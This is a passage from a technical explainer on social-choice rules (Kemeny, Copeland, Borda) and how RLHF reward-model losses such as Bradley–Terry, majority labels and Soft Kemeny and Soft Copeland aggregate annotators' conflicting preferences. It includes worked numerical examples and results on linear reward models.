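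Another objection is that these rules give a bare majority too much power. If more than half the annotators submit the same ranking, that ranking agrees with every pairwise majority, and both Kemeny and Copeland return it unchanged. In the five-annotator example, the three annotators who rank A≻B≻C therefore determine the whole result. Lederer and colleagues give the example of someone searching for a hotel who wants price to count for 60%, reviews for 30% and location for 10%. Kemeny would sort the hotels by price alone. Lederer and colleagues accept this kind of majority control in elections, but where every input should have some influence, they recommend squaring the distances before averaging them.

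### The most likely ranking

Kemeny also has a statistical justification, which goes back to Condorcet. Suppose there is one true ranking of the responses, and annotators order each pair correctly with the same probability p, greater than one half, and with independent errors. An annotator whose answers form a cycle starts again. Statisticians call this the Mallows model.

For n annotators and m responses, let N = n · m(m − 1)/2 be the total number of pairwise judgements. If R is the true ranking, the probability of the observed answers is proportional to

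p^(N − D(R)) · (1 − p)^(D(R)).

Each additional disagreement multiplies this probability by (1 − p)/p, which is less than one. The ranking with the fewest disagreements therefore makes the data most probable, whatever the exact value of p. With p = 0.6, the eleven annotators' answers are 2.25 times as probable under A≻B≻C as under B≻C≻A, the next best ranking.

Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, credits Condorcet with this method of finding the most likely ranking, but rejects the related claim that the Condorcet winner is always the response most likely to be best. Borda sometimes gives a better estimate.

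In the example with five annotators, if p = 0.55 and every ranking was equally plausible before they answered, the most likely ranking is A≻B≻C, at 29%. But B≻A≻C and B≻C≻A are also fairly likely, while A≻C≻B is not. Adding up the rankings that put each response first gives B a 44% chance of being the best response and A a 40% chance. A becomes the more likely best response once p exceeds about 0.59. Someone who accepts the Mallows model and only wants the best response may therefore have reason to choose B when annotators are very unreliable.

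The Bradley–Terry model instead assumes that the probability of a correct answer rises with the gap between two rewards, so a lopsided result is evidence of a large gap. This is why B's unanimous win over C helped lift B above A. The Mallows model assumes that all pairs are equally hard to judge, so the same result only makes it more certain that B belongs above C.

For language models, it is implausible that annotators are equally likely to err on every pair, because telling a good answer from a useless one is easier than choosing between two close paraphrases. Bradley–Terry allows error rates to differ between pairs, but it has to fit every win rate with one number per response.

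According to Clémençon and Irurozki, both models imply that majorities are transitive. With enough data from either model, cycles disappear, and Copeland and Kemeny both recover the true order. A persistent cycle is thus evidence against both models. The models also assume that annotators share a standard. If they don't, Kemeny has to be justified by properties such as consistency.

### Irrelevant responses and copies

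Arrow's theorem implies that neither rule can satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the cycle shows how they violate it. Suppose all eleven annotators move B to the bottom of their rankings and leave the order of A and C unchanged. C still beats A by 6 to 5, and A and C now both beat B, so both rules return C≻A≻B. Previously, Kemeny placed A above C and Copeland tied them. Moving B has therefore changed the collective order of A and C, although no annotator changed how they ranked those two.

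Borda violates independence even when the majorities are consistent, as adding C to the five-annotator example showed. Copeland and Kemeny satisfy it if there are no cycles or tied pairs before or after a change, because both rules then order each pair by its own majority, regardless of the other responses.

Phung and Hamel list a limited form of independence among Kemeny's properties. It is based on the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside it. Removing a response from outside this set doesn't change the winner, even when there is a cycle. Copeland has the same property, because each member of the set loses exactly one win when an outside response is removed.

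Copies of a response inside the cycle can still change the outcome. Suppose the eleven annotators also see a rewording of C and judge it exactly as they judge C. B now beats two responses, while A, C and the rewording beat one each, so Copeland puts B first. Kemeny keeps A first, because placing A above both versions of C overrules two one-vote majorities, while placing B first overrules A's three-vote majority over B. With four versions of C, keeping A first would overrule four one-vote majorities, so Kemeny also switches to B. In the five-annotator example, no number of copies of B or C could displace A, because A beats every version of both.

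### Computing a Kemeny ranking

Copeland scores are easy to compute. For 100 responses, a program checks the majority in each of 4,950 pairs and counts the wins.

Kemeny is harder to compute because the number of possible rankings grows quickly with the number of responses. Four responses have 24 rankings and eight have 40,320, so a developer who ranks a handful of responses separately for each prompt can check them all. But twenty responses have about 2.4 × 10^18. According to *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, finding the Kemeny ranking, or even just its winner, is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the number of responses.

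Exact methods usually turn the problem into an integer program. For each pair, a variable c(x,y) equals 1 if x ranks above y and 0 otherwise. The program minimises the number of disagreements subject to two conditions:

- c(x,y) + c(y,x) = 1 for every pair, so that one response ranks above the other;
- c(x,y) + c(y,z) + c(z,x) ≥ 1 for every three responses, which rules out cycles.

For 100 responses there are more than 300,000 conditions of the second kind. Phung and Hamel (2025) report in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules* that general commercial solvers become slow and unpredictable at about this size.

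Their remedy is to settle as many pairs as possible beforehand. Suppose a majority prefers x to y. A Kemeny ranking can place y above x only if the responses ranked between them make up for overruling that majority. If no set of responses in between could do so, x ranks above y in every Kemeny ranking, and the program can treat that order as fixed. The settled pairs often split the responses into blocks, with everything in one block ranking above everything in the next. A solver can then rank each block separately.

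Phung and Hamel tested the method on artificial data from the Mallows model, with 500 candidates and ten voters. When voters had about a 54% chance of ordering a pair correctly, one version settled 99.5% of pairs. The largest block contained 39 candidates on average, compared with 206 under an earlier method. At about 51%, it still settled 95% of pairs, but nearly all candidates remained in a single block.

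Real rankings were easier to solve. On a laptop, the method solved all but four of more than 5,000 instances from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, within 300 seconds each. The largest had about 1,080 candidates. The Kemeny rule is therefore practical for lists far longer than annotators would normally compare for one prompt, although an exact solver can still fail on very noisy data.

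When exact solutions take too long, a developer can use an approximation. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* mentions a polynomial-time approximation scheme, a method that gets within any chosen percentage of the minimum number of disagreements but takes longer as that percentage shrinks. It also shows that a simple voting rule by Nicolaus Tideman approximates the Kemeny winner to within a factor of two. If annotators have submitted complete rankings, an even simpler method is to choose the submitted ranking that disagrees least with the others. This ranking has at most twice as many disagreements as the Kemeny ranking, because the distance between two annotators' rankings is never more than the sum of their distances from the Kemeny ranking.

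## Training reward models to follow majorities

The Copeland and Kemeny rules start from a complete table of votes on one prompt. A reward model instead learns from scattered comparisons on thousands of prompts, using gradient descent, which needs a loss that changes smoothly with the rewards. Developers can make the model follow majorities either by labeling each pair with only the majority's choice or by keeping every vote and changing the loss. Both approaches produce a scalar reward, so the policy training that follows stays the same.

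### Replacing votes with majority labels

Suppose several annotators compare each pair of responses. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, propose keeping one label per pair, for the response that most of them preferred, and then fitting the Bradley–Terry model as usual. The loss becomes

L(r) = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))), summed over all pairs in which a majority prefers a to b.

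They call the method Copeland RLHF, because the fitted rewards rank responses by Copeland score. The proof is the Borda proof with different data. At the minimum of a Bradley–Terry loss, the fitted win probabilities of each response add up to its observed wins. Majority labels turn every observed win share into 0 or 1, so the observed wins are simply the number of responses that a beats:

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Copeland(a), summed over all other responses b.

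By the same reasoning as for Borda, a response with a higher Copeland score has a higher reward.

Like the Borda proof, this argument needs a finite minimum, which does not exist when there is a Condorcet winner. Adding the same small penalty, (λ/2) Σ r², restores one without changing the ranking.

For the five annotators, the majority labels are A over B, A over C and B over C. If each pair counts once and λ = 0.1, the rewards of A, B and C are about 1.76, 0 and −1.76. A ranks first, whereas the fit to the individual votes put B first. But the three-to-two majority for A over B produces the same reward gap as the unanimous preference for B over C. The gap also depends on the penalty, and grows from about 1.76 to about 3.4 when λ is reduced to 0.01.

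With β = 10 and a starting model that produces A and B equally often, a reward gap of 1.76 makes the trained policy produce A about 44 million times as often as B. When the reward model was fit to the five votes on A and B alone, the ratio was 58. Majority labels change the strength of the training signal as well as its direction, so developers who use them may need a smaller β.

In the eleven annotators' cycle, each response wins once, so equal rewards satisfy all three equations. The policy then produces the three responses in the same proportions as the starting model. Kemeny's rule, by contrast, would rank A first. According to *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (2026), for complete rankings, Copeland's ranking has at most four times as many disagreements as Kemeny's.

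If the majorities agree with some ranking, a simpler argument also proves PMC. Every misordered pair adds at least 0.69 to the loss, while scaling up rewards that follow the majority ranking brings the total close to zero. Any fit with a total loss below 0.69 therefore orders every labelled pair correctly, even if some pairs appear more often than others. The argument requires a reward model flexible enough to follow the majorities, and Ge and colleagues had already shown that the same loss guarantees less when rewards are linear.

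*Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes majority labels as standard practice when several people judge each comparison. It compares reward models trained on majority labels with models trained on every annotator's label separately. In theory, the second kind should give disputed pairs smaller reward gaps. In the experiments, however, both kinds gave disputed pairs gaps similar to those of pairs on which annotators agreed.

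### One label per comparison

Xiao and colleagues also use their result to explain why ordinary RLHF works well despite the Borda theorem. A second annotator for every comparison would double the cost, so developers usually pay for only one. Every observed share is then 0 or 1, and the only label is also the majority label. Standard training therefore satisfies PMC and ranks the Condorcet winner first. They call this largely incidental, a by-product of cost. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) repeats the result for the case where a single evaluator labels each comparison.

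The theorem is correct, but its majorities are majorities of one. It shows that the reward agrees with the recorded labels, and one person's label can easily differ from what most people would have chosen. Suppose that for each of the three pairs in the five-annotator example, a developer picks one of the five people at random and records only that person's answer. Everybody prefers B to C, so the outcome depends on A's two comparisons, each of which A wins with probability 0.6:

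- with probability 36%, A beats both and the fit returns A≻B≻C;
- with probability 24%, A beats B but loses to C, which creates a cycle and equal rewards;
- with probability 24%, A loses to B but beats C, and the fit returns B≻A≻C;
- with probability 16%, A loses both, and the fit returns B≻C≻A.

A is the Condorcet winner among the five people, but it ranks first only 36% of the time, compared with 40% for B. In the second case, a cycle arises even though none of the five people has cyclic preferences.

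Some projects give all the responses to a prompt to the same person. InstructGPT's annotators, for example, ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A reward fitted to one prompt alone then reproduces one person's ranking. If 60% of annotators rank A first and 40% rank B first, A would come first for 60% of prompts and B for 40%, depending on who ranked the responses.

A reward model, however, fits all the prompts together. Suppose the data contain thousands of prompts from people panicking about presentations, each with a blunt answer, a gentle one and a gentle one with padding, and one random annotator labels each comparison. A model that has learned to distinguish the three kinds of answer will give each kind roughly the same reward across prompts. Its loss then depends on how often blunt answers beat gentle ones across the whole dataset, about 60% of the time. The loss is the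 same as if every annotator had voted on every pair, and minimising it ranks the gentle answer first, as Borda does.

To follow the individual labels instead, the model would have to memorise that the annotator on one prompt liked bluntness and the annotator on the next did not. That would not help with new prompts, which are the reason for having a reward model. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) argues, for the same reason, that guarantees such as PO should extend to comparisons absent from the training data. The one-label theorem applies less to a reward model the more it generalises.

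Much of the theory already treats training as estimating the share of a population that prefers one response to the other, however few people label any given pair. Halpern and colleagues, for example, at times treat a comparison as the answer of an annotator sampled from that population. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that pooling many people's comparisons estimates one score, shaped by the sampling scheme, the assumed model of the labels and the loss, rather than a neutral human preference.

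Collecting several votes per pair and taking the majority helps, but three votes may be too few. With three random annotators, the majority prefers A to B 64.8% of the time. A needs two-thirds to rank first in this example, so a reward model that pools these labels across prompts still ranks B first. With five annotators, the majority prefers A 68.3% of the time, which is just enough. Xiao and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it needs more annotators and data.

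The one-label result therefore doesn't show that RLHF succeeds because it follows public majorities. A reward model can satisfy PMC with respect to its labels and still rank responses in an order that most annotators would reject.

### A smooth count of disagreements

Changing the loss avoids having to compute a majority for each pair first. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes losses that apply to one vote at a time and are meant to reproduce particular voting rules. Let Δ = r(a) − r(b), and let y be +1 if the annotator chose a and −1 if they chose b. Then yΔ is positive when the chosen option has the higher reward.

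Kemeny's rule minimises the number of disagreements, so the natural loss is 1 when yΔ is negative and 0 when it is positive. Gradient descent can't use this loss, because it is flat everywhere except at the jump, and small changes in the rewards leave it unchanged. The Soft Kemeny loss replaces the jump with a smooth slope:

ℓ(Δ, y) = σ(−yΔ/τ).

The temperature τ sets the width of the slope. With τ = 1, a vote adds 0.12 to the loss if the chosen response scores 2 higher than the other and 0.88 if it scores 2 lower. With τ = 0.1, these values are practically 0 and 1.

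Averaging over annotators shows how the loss combines their votes. For one pair, the expected loss is

P(a≻b) · σ(−Δ/τ) + P(b≻a) · σ(Δ/τ) = ½ − M(a,b) · (σ(Δ/τ) − ½).

If a has the higher reward, σ(Δ/τ) approaches 1 as τ approaches zero, so the expression approaches ½ − ½M(a,b). This equals P(b≻a), the share of annotators who disagree with placing a above b. The loss summed over all pairs therefore approaches the number of disagreements D(R) divided by the number of annotators. For the eleven annotators, this limit is 12/11 for A≻B≻C and 14/11 for B≻C≻A.

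An and colleagues prove the corresponding result for reward models. As the temperature falls to zero, the rewards that minimise the loss converge to a reward whose ranking has the fewest expected disagreements of any ranking the model can express. If the model can express a Kemeny ranking, this ranking is a Kemeny ranking.

The loss in the theorem counts disagreements with the comparisons in the dataset, so minimising it gives Kemeny's rule only if annotators compare all pairs equally often. Suppose the eleven annotators' data contain four times as many comparisons of C with A as of each other pair. The one-vote majority for C over A then counts as four votes, more than the three-vote majority for A over B, so B≻C≻A has the lowest loss. When the majorities are consistent, uneven sampling does not change the best ranking, because the majority ranking minimises the term for each pair separately.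 A Borda ranking can change with the weights even then.

Temperature and reward size are also interchangeable, since dividing τ by ten has the same effect as multiplying every reward by ten. σ((r(a) − r(b))/τ) is the probability that a outranks b after independent Gumbel noise, scaled by τ, is added to each reward. At finite rewards, the loss is therefore an average of the losses of several possible rankings, so it can't be lower than the loss of the best one. If nothing limits the rewards, they keep growing, so a penalty or a stopping rule has to determine the reward gaps that the policy later exponentiates, as with majority labels.

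### Where the gradient vanishes

With s = σ(−yΔ/τ), the gradient of the Soft Kemeny loss is

dℓ/dΔ = −(y/τ) · s · (1 − s).

The gradient always has the right sign, so a training step on a single vote moves the two rewards towards the annotator's choice. It is largest, at 1/(4τ), when the rewards are equal, and shrinks as they move apart in either direction. With τ = 1, it compares with the Bradley–Terry gradient as follows.

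| yΔ, the gap in favour of the annotator's choice | Size of Bradley–Terry gradient | Size of Soft Kemeny gradient |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

An and colleagues point out that the gradient vanishes on pairs that the model orders correctly and confidently. This suits a rule that counts disagreements, because widening a gap that is already correct doesn't remove any disagreements. But the formula is symmetric, so the gradient also vanishes on pairs that the model orders confidently and wrongly. At a gap of 5 in the wrong direction, the Bradley–Terry gradient is about 150 times as large.

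Weak gradients on badly misordered pairs stop a few unusual votes from dominating the fit, but they also mean training can get stuck. For example, with the eleven annotators and τ = 1, gradient descent starting from rewards of 5 for B, 0 for C and −5 for A keeps the order B≻C≻A, which has 14 disagreements. A≻B≻C has only 12, but to reach it, training would have to pass through B≻A≻C, which has 15. A reward model that starts from random or pretrained weights can begin training with some pairs misordered this badly.

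If the rewards start equal, every vote contributes a gradient of the same size, so each reward initially moves in proportion to its response's total majority margin, which gives the Borda ranking. With the five annotators, the totals are 0.4 for A, 0.8 for B and −1.2 for C, so B moves ahead of A at first. The majority for A over B brings A to the top only after B's reward is so far above C's that the unanimous vote for B over C has little effect on the gradient. If a developer stops training early, or sets the temperature so high that the rewards never leave this initial range, the Soft Kemeny loss produces the Borda ranking it was supposed to replace.

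Starting at a high temperature and lowering it gradually would avoid some of these traps, but no schedule is likely to avoid all of them efficiently, because the low-temperature limit is the original Kemeny problem. That problem is NP-hard even for three voters, as *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (2026) reports. When there are only a handful of responses, a developer can compute the exact ranking and check the outcome against it.

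### The same loss as a model of noise

Tang and Feng (2025) derive almost the same loss statistically in *Beyond Pairwise*. They assume that an annotator picks the better of two responses to prompt x with probability 1/(1 + φ(x)), however much better it is, where φ(x) lies between 0 and 1. For a single pair, this is the Mallows model. A misordered pair multiplies the likelihood by φ(x), so it adds −log φ(x) to the loss. Replacing the resulting step function with a sigmoid gives the Soft Kemeny loss multiplied by −log φ(x).

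The weight gives more influence to prompts on which annotators answer reliably. The penalty for a disagreement is 0.41 if annotators choose correctly 60% of the time and 2.20 if they do so 90% of the time. Tang and Feng estimate the weight from a measure of entropy. They also replace the reward with DPO's expression for it, which lets them train the policy directly, though the policy still encodes a scalar reward.

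They trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct with this loss and compared it with DPO. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model compares answers to 805 questions with GPT-4-Turbo's answers. The new loss won 48.7% of the time and DPO 40.2%. With a correction for answer length, DPO was slightly ahead, by 41.2% to 39.3%, so longer answers probably account for much of the gain. On Arena-Hard's 500 technical problems, the new loss scored 36.5% and DPO 32.6%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

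These results show that gradient descent on a Kemeny-style loss can train a language model about as well as DPO. They can't show how this method handles disagreement, because a single reward model supplied all the preference labels. Preferences based on one scalar reward never conflict or form cycles, so every aggregation rule would have been recovering the same ranking.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, explain another attraction of the sigmoid. For any gap, the costs of the two possible labels add up to 1, because σ(−z) + σ(z) = 1. Suppose a fraction ε of labels, below one half, are flipped at random. A label with a cost of ℓ then has an expected cost of

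(1 − ε)ℓ + ε(1 − ℓ) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ + ε.

The noisy loss is a rescaled and shifted version of the clean one, so the same reward function minimises both. The two Bradley–Terry penalties do not sum to a constant, so random errors can change which reward function minimises that loss. With unlimited data and completely flexible rewards, uniform errors would also preserve Borda's order, since they shrink every margin by the same factor, but the sigmoid's guarantee also covers restricted reward models.

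The algebra is the same whether the flipped labels are errors or sincere preferences. If 40% of annotators disagree with the other 60% on every pair, minimizing the Soft Kemeny loss selects the reward that would be best for the 60% alone. This counts as robustness only if the 40% made mistakes.

### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Soft Condorcet Optimization, an earlier method that Lanctot and colleagues published in 2025, uses the same smooth count to rank AI agents by their results on many tasks. It treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents. The method gives every agent a numerical rating and uses gradient descent to minimise a loss, which sums a sigmoid of the rating gap over every pair of agents in every ranking. Sorting the agents by rating gives the final ranking.

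*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) applies this method to 16 game-playing algorithms, with each game as one voter. The ratings must lie between 0 and 1,000, which stops them from growing without limit and gives the temperature a fixed scale. Sixteen evenly spaced ratings would be about 67 points apart, so the sigmoid approximates a step function between neighbours only if the temperature is well below 67.

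The mathematics carries over to reward models, but ranking agents is an easier task because the list of agents is fixed and each agent has its own rating. *Approximating Condorcet Ordering for Vector-valued Mathematical Morphology* (2025), which uses the method to order the vector values in images, notes that a different set of items requires solving the problem again. A reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so its ratings come from shared parameters, and correcting one pair can disturb others. Success at ranking agents is therefore evidence that the optimisation can work, but it does not show how the resulting reward would generalise.

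### What the Soft Copeland loss computes

An and colleagues propose a second loss, intended to reproduce the Copeland rule. With κ as a parameter that controls how quickly the score levels off, they define

s(Δ) = tanh[κ(σ(Δ/τ) − ½)],

which rises from below 0 to above 0 as Δ does and flattens out at both ends. The Soft Copeland loss for one vote is

−y · s(Δ) + (λ/2)Δ².

The first term rewards agreement with the vote, but hardly increases once the gap is large. The second term is a penalty that keeps the rewards finite. The idea is that Copeland's method counts only wins and losses, so a loss function that levels off should not depend on the size of a win.

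It does ignore the size of the gap between rewards. Copeland, however, ignores the size of the majority among annotators, which is a different quantity. Averaged over annotators, the loss for a pair is

−M(a,b) · s(Δ) + (λ/2)Δ²,

and the majority margin M(a,b) enters at full strength. Without the penalty, as κ grows, s(Δ) approaches +1 when a has the higher reward and −1 when b does. The sum over all pairs then approaches −S(R), where S(R) is the total margin that Kemeny's rule maximises. The limit of the Soft Copeland loss is therefore Kemeny's rule.

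The two theorems that An and colleagues prove about this loss are consistent with that conclusion. The first shows that, for one pair in isolation, the best gap has the same sign as the majority margin. Bradley–Terry has the same property, and the result is equally compatible with Borda, Copeland and Kemeny, which all follow the majority when there are only two responses. The second theorem defines a response's score as the sum of s(Δ) over its opponents and shows that, in the limit, this score equals wins minus losses. But the fitted reward determines these wins and losses, so the score is just the number of responses with lower rewards minus the number with higher rewards. That would be true of any reward function, however it was trained, so the theorem implies nothing about the annotators' majorities.

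When the eleven annotators also compare the rewording of C, Copeland ranks B first and Kemeny ranks A first, so the example tests which rule the Soft Copeland loss follows. Measured in votes, the ranking with A first, then B, then the two versions of C has S(R) = 3 + 7 + 7 − 1 − 1 = 15. The ranking with B first, then the versions of C, then A has S(R) = 7 + 7 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 13. Because the first total is higher, the Soft Copeland loss ranks A first, as Kemeny does, if its penalty is weak enough.

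This loss could not have produced Copeland's ranking in the limit, because any loss that adds up over individual votes and depends only on the ranking satisfies consistency, which Copeland violates. Copeland depends on the sign of each pair's margin, so a developer who wants to use it has to count the votes on each pair before training, as the method of Xiao and colleagues requires.

The strength of the penalty also affects the ranking. When λ is large, the gaps stay small and s(Δ) is almost proportional to Δ, so the best reward for each response is proportional to its total majority margin, which again gives Borda's ranking. For the five annotators, with κ = τ = 1, B ranks first when λ is above about 0.047 and A ranks first when it is below. An and colleagues say the loss chooses the Condorcet winner, but this holds only if the penalty is weak.

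| Training method | Rule in the ideal case | First among five annotators | First among eleven annotators | First among eleven, with C reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry on every vote | Borda | B | B | B |
| Bradley–Terry on majority labels | Copeland | A | three-way tie | B |
| Soft Kemeny, low temperature | Kemeny | A | A | A |
| Soft Copeland, weak penalty | Kemeny | A | A | A |
| Soft Copeland, strong penalty | Borda | B | B | B |

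The difference is unimportant when the majorities are consistent, since Copeland and Kemeny then agree. When there is a cycle, it matters to a developer who chose the loss for its name and expects narrow and wide majorities to count equally. In a later review, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) warn that training objectives may contain unintended normative commitments, and the Soft Copeland loss is an example.

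### The synthetic tests

An and colleagues tested their losses on artificial preferences among 5, 7 or 9 alternatives. Each alternative had its own freely adjustable score, so the model could express any ranking. They generated votes from four preference structures: ordinary utilities, nearly tied utilities, widely separated utilities, and a majority cycle. For each structure, they trained with Bradley–Terry, Soft Copeland and Soft Kemeny at a range of temperatures and other settings. They checked whether the top alternative was the Copeland winner and counted how many pairs the model ordered differently from the Kemeny ranking.

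Soft Kemeny came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley–Terry did. Soft Copeland found the Copeland winner when the majority structure was stable, but was sensitive to its settings when preferences were nearly tied. Bradley–Terry missed the Copeland winner in the cyclic and nearly tied cases.

In a second experiment, each vote came from one of several hidden contexts with different utilities, similar to the hidden context Siththaranjan and colleagues describe. As the mixture of contexts changed, Bradley–Terry often failed to choose the Condorcet winner. Soft Kemeny always chose it when there was one, and Soft Copeland chose it when the winner was stable.

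The results support the view that these losses can recover majority rankings from individual votes when rewards are unrestricted. They are weaker evidence about which majority rule each loss implements, because Soft Copeland succeeded mainly where majorities were stable, and a Condorcet winner comes first under both Copeland and Kemeny. A test that better distinguishes the rules would use cycles in which they have different winners, such as the one with the reworded response.

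An and colleagues report that Bradley–Terry stayed far from the Kemeny ranking in all four structures, including those in which every alternative has a single utility. In those structures, Borda scores and majorities give the same order if the chance of winning rises with the gap in utility, as is usual in such simulations. Bradley–Terry should then recover the Kemeny ranking, given enough data and training, so a tendency to follow Borda scores doesn't explain the distance. Sampling noise or incomplete optimisation could explain it, and either might also have affected the comparison in the other structures.

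The tests involve no text, shared parameters or policy. An and colleagues acknowledge that their theory concerns ideal minimisers, and that limited data, a misspecified model and interactions with policy training may affect the outcome in practice. Shared parameters are the most basic complication, because they can prevent a reward model from representing the majority's ranking.

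## When the reward model cannot express the majority's ranking

A reward model scores every response with the same parameters, so it cannot raise one reward without changing others. Ge and colleagues study the simplest version of this problem, which they call linear social choice. In this setting, rules that satisfy Pareto optimality in ordinary voting theory no longer do, so they can rank a response below one that everyone considers worse.

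### Rankings that a weighted sum can produce

Linear social choice uses linear rewards, which are weighted sums of fixed features. If the vector x lists the d features of a prompt and response, and θ lists the weights, the reward is the dot product

r(x) = ⟨θ, x⟩ = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d.

A developer who freezes a language model and trains only a final linear layer on top has a linear reward model. Ge and colleagues also assume that each annotator ranks responses by their own weighted sum of the responses' features.

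With two features, only the direction of θ affects the ranking, and as that direction turns through a full circle, any two responses swap places exactly twice. Four responses form six pairs, so at most 12 of the 24 possible rankings are attainable. For ten responses, the limit is 90 out of about 3.6 million. More features make more rankings attainable. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* proves that with d features, every ranking is attainable if there are at most d + 1 responses and their feature vectors are in general position. Real reward models have thousands of features, but the same weights have to score responses to many thousands of prompts.

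A linear reward model may be unable to rank a Condorcet winner first. In an example by Ge and colleagues, six responses lie at +1 and −1 on each of three axes, and a seventh lies at (¼, ¼, ¼). Three annotators each rank a different axis response first and the seventh response second, so the seventh beats every other response by at least two votes to one. But its reward is at most three quarters of the largest absolute weight, and one of the axis responses always has a reward equal to that absolute weight. PMC therefore imposes no requirement here.

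### How a unanimous preference loses

Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training of a linear reward can violate both Pareto optimality (PO) and pairwise majority consistency (PMC), even if every annotator ranks every response. The theorem covers essentially every convex loss developers would consider, including the exponential and hinge losses. The proof uses three responses and a near-copy of each.

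Suppose the two features are detail and politeness, measured from an arbitrary zero. Three of five annotators care mostly about politeness, with weights of 0.5 on detail and 2 on politeness. The other two dislike detail and ignore politeness, with weights of −1 and 0. The last column gives the rewards that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, for which θ is about (0.22, 0.09).

| Response | Detail | Politeness | Score for the three | Score for the two | Fitted reward |
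|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 3.00 | −2.0 | 0.53 |
| a′ | 1.9 | 1 | 2.95 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2.50 | −1.0 | 0.31 |
| b′ | 0.9 | 1 | 2.45 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

All five annotators prefer c′ to c, three because it is slightly more polite and two because it is slightly less detailed. The fitted reward still ranks c above c′, which violates Pareto optimality (PO). It also violates pairwise majority consistency (PMC), because the first three annotators form a majority and the reward model can produce their ranking by using their weights.

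The error starts with a, b and c, which three annotators rank in that order and two rank in reverse. The best fit to these rankings puts b's reward halfway between the other two. A weight on detail alone produces exactly that spacing, because detail takes the values 2, 1 and 0, while politeness can't separate a from b. Comparisons record only which response won, so the fitted model attributes the majority's preference to detail, even though that preference is mostly due to politeness. The model then gives c′ a lower reward than c because c′ is less detailed.

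The unanimous vote is too weak to correct this, because getting the order of c and c′ wrong increases the penalty only slightly. Their features are so similar that moderate weights always give them similar rewards. Giving c′ the same reward as c would require a politeness weight twice the detail weight. The best such weights would lower the penalty on this pair by about 0.009 per annotator, but raise the penalties on the other pairs by about 0.016.

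Hollender and Kraiczy compare the weights to a finite budget. If annotators agreed about everything, training could keep scaling θ up until every penalty was close to zero. Disagreement limits how large the weights get, because a wide reward gap adds a heavy penalty for every annotator who preferred the lower-reward response. Frequent comparisons and comparisons between responses with very different features then have the most influence on the weights.

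An explicit limit on the weights can have the same effect with only one annotator. Suppose the annotator's weights are (0.5, 1) and the responses are at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). The annotator prefers the third response to the second. If training may use only weight vectors of length 1, the Bradley–Terry optimum is close to (1, 0), which reverses that preference.

For the general proof, Ge and colleagues first place each copy at the same point as its original. The loss is then four times the loss for a, b and c alone, plus a constant, so the same weights minimize both. Moving the copies a very short distance changes those weights too little to bring c′ above c. *Axiom Satisfiability* points out that the published proof contains an incorrect weight vector, but the error is easy to correct, and the weights in the table avoid it.

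### Why majority directions are not enough

One remedy is to replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, as Xiao and colleagues do in Copeland RLHF. Ge and colleagues prove that this restores PMC for linear rewards. If some weights produce the majority's ranking, scaling them up gives a lower loss than any other ranking can reach. In the example above, training on majority labels therefore ranks c′ above c.

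PO still fails when the reward model cannot express the majority's ranking. This holds for every rule for linear rewards that uses only which option the majority prefers in each pair, and not the size of that majority.

The proof extends the earlier geometry to four features. Eight responses lie at +1 and −1 on the four axes, and a ninth, c*, lies at (⅕, ⅕, ⅕, ⅕). Again, no weights can rank c* first, so any rule must rank another response above it. Five voters each rank one of the four +1 responses first, c* second, the other +1 responses next, and the −1 responses last.

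Ge and colleagues construct four sets of votes with the same majority directions. In each set, a different positive response receives no first-place votes. Since c* is second on every ballot, all five voters prefer c* to that response. They also prefer c* to every negative response.

A rule that uses only majority directions must return the same ranking for all four sets of votes. Whichever response it ranks above c*, there is a set in which everybody prefers c* to that response. The rule cannot avoid overruling this unanimous preference, because a three-to-two majority and a unanimous one produce the same majority label.

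### Leximax Copeland subject to PO

Ge and colleagues solve this by giving the rule one more piece of information, the list of unanimous preferences. Their rule, leximax Copeland subject to PO (LCPO), fills the ranking from the top:

1. Compute each response's Copeland score, and list every pair on which all annotators agree.
2. For the first position, consider the responses in order of their Copeland scores. Choose the first one that some weights can rank at the top while respecting every unanimous preference.
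3. Keep that choice fixed and fill the second position in the same way, then continue down the ranking.

A linear program carries out each check. It looks for weights θ such that

r(a) ≥ r(b) + 1

for every pair in which a has to rank above b. These pairs include the unanimous preferences, the positions already filled, and the candidate for the current position against everything below it. The margin of 1 excludes ties but no strict ranking, since multiplying θ by a large number widens every gap. The number of programs grows at most with the square of the number of responses. Nine responses need no more than 45.

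In the set of votes where nobody ranks c₁, the positive response on the first axis, at the top, the Copeland scores are 8 for c*, 6 each for c₁ and c₂, and 5 each for c₃ and c₄. LCPO tries c* in first place, but no weights rank it first. It then rejects c₁ because every voter prefers c* to c₁. It accepts c₂ because one voter's weights rank c₂ first. That voter ranks c* second, c₁ third and c₃ fourth, and LCPO reproduces the voter's entire ranking if it breaks the tie between c₃ and c₄ in favour of c₃. In another set of votes with the same majorities, nobody ranks c₂ first, and LCPO puts c₁ first instead.

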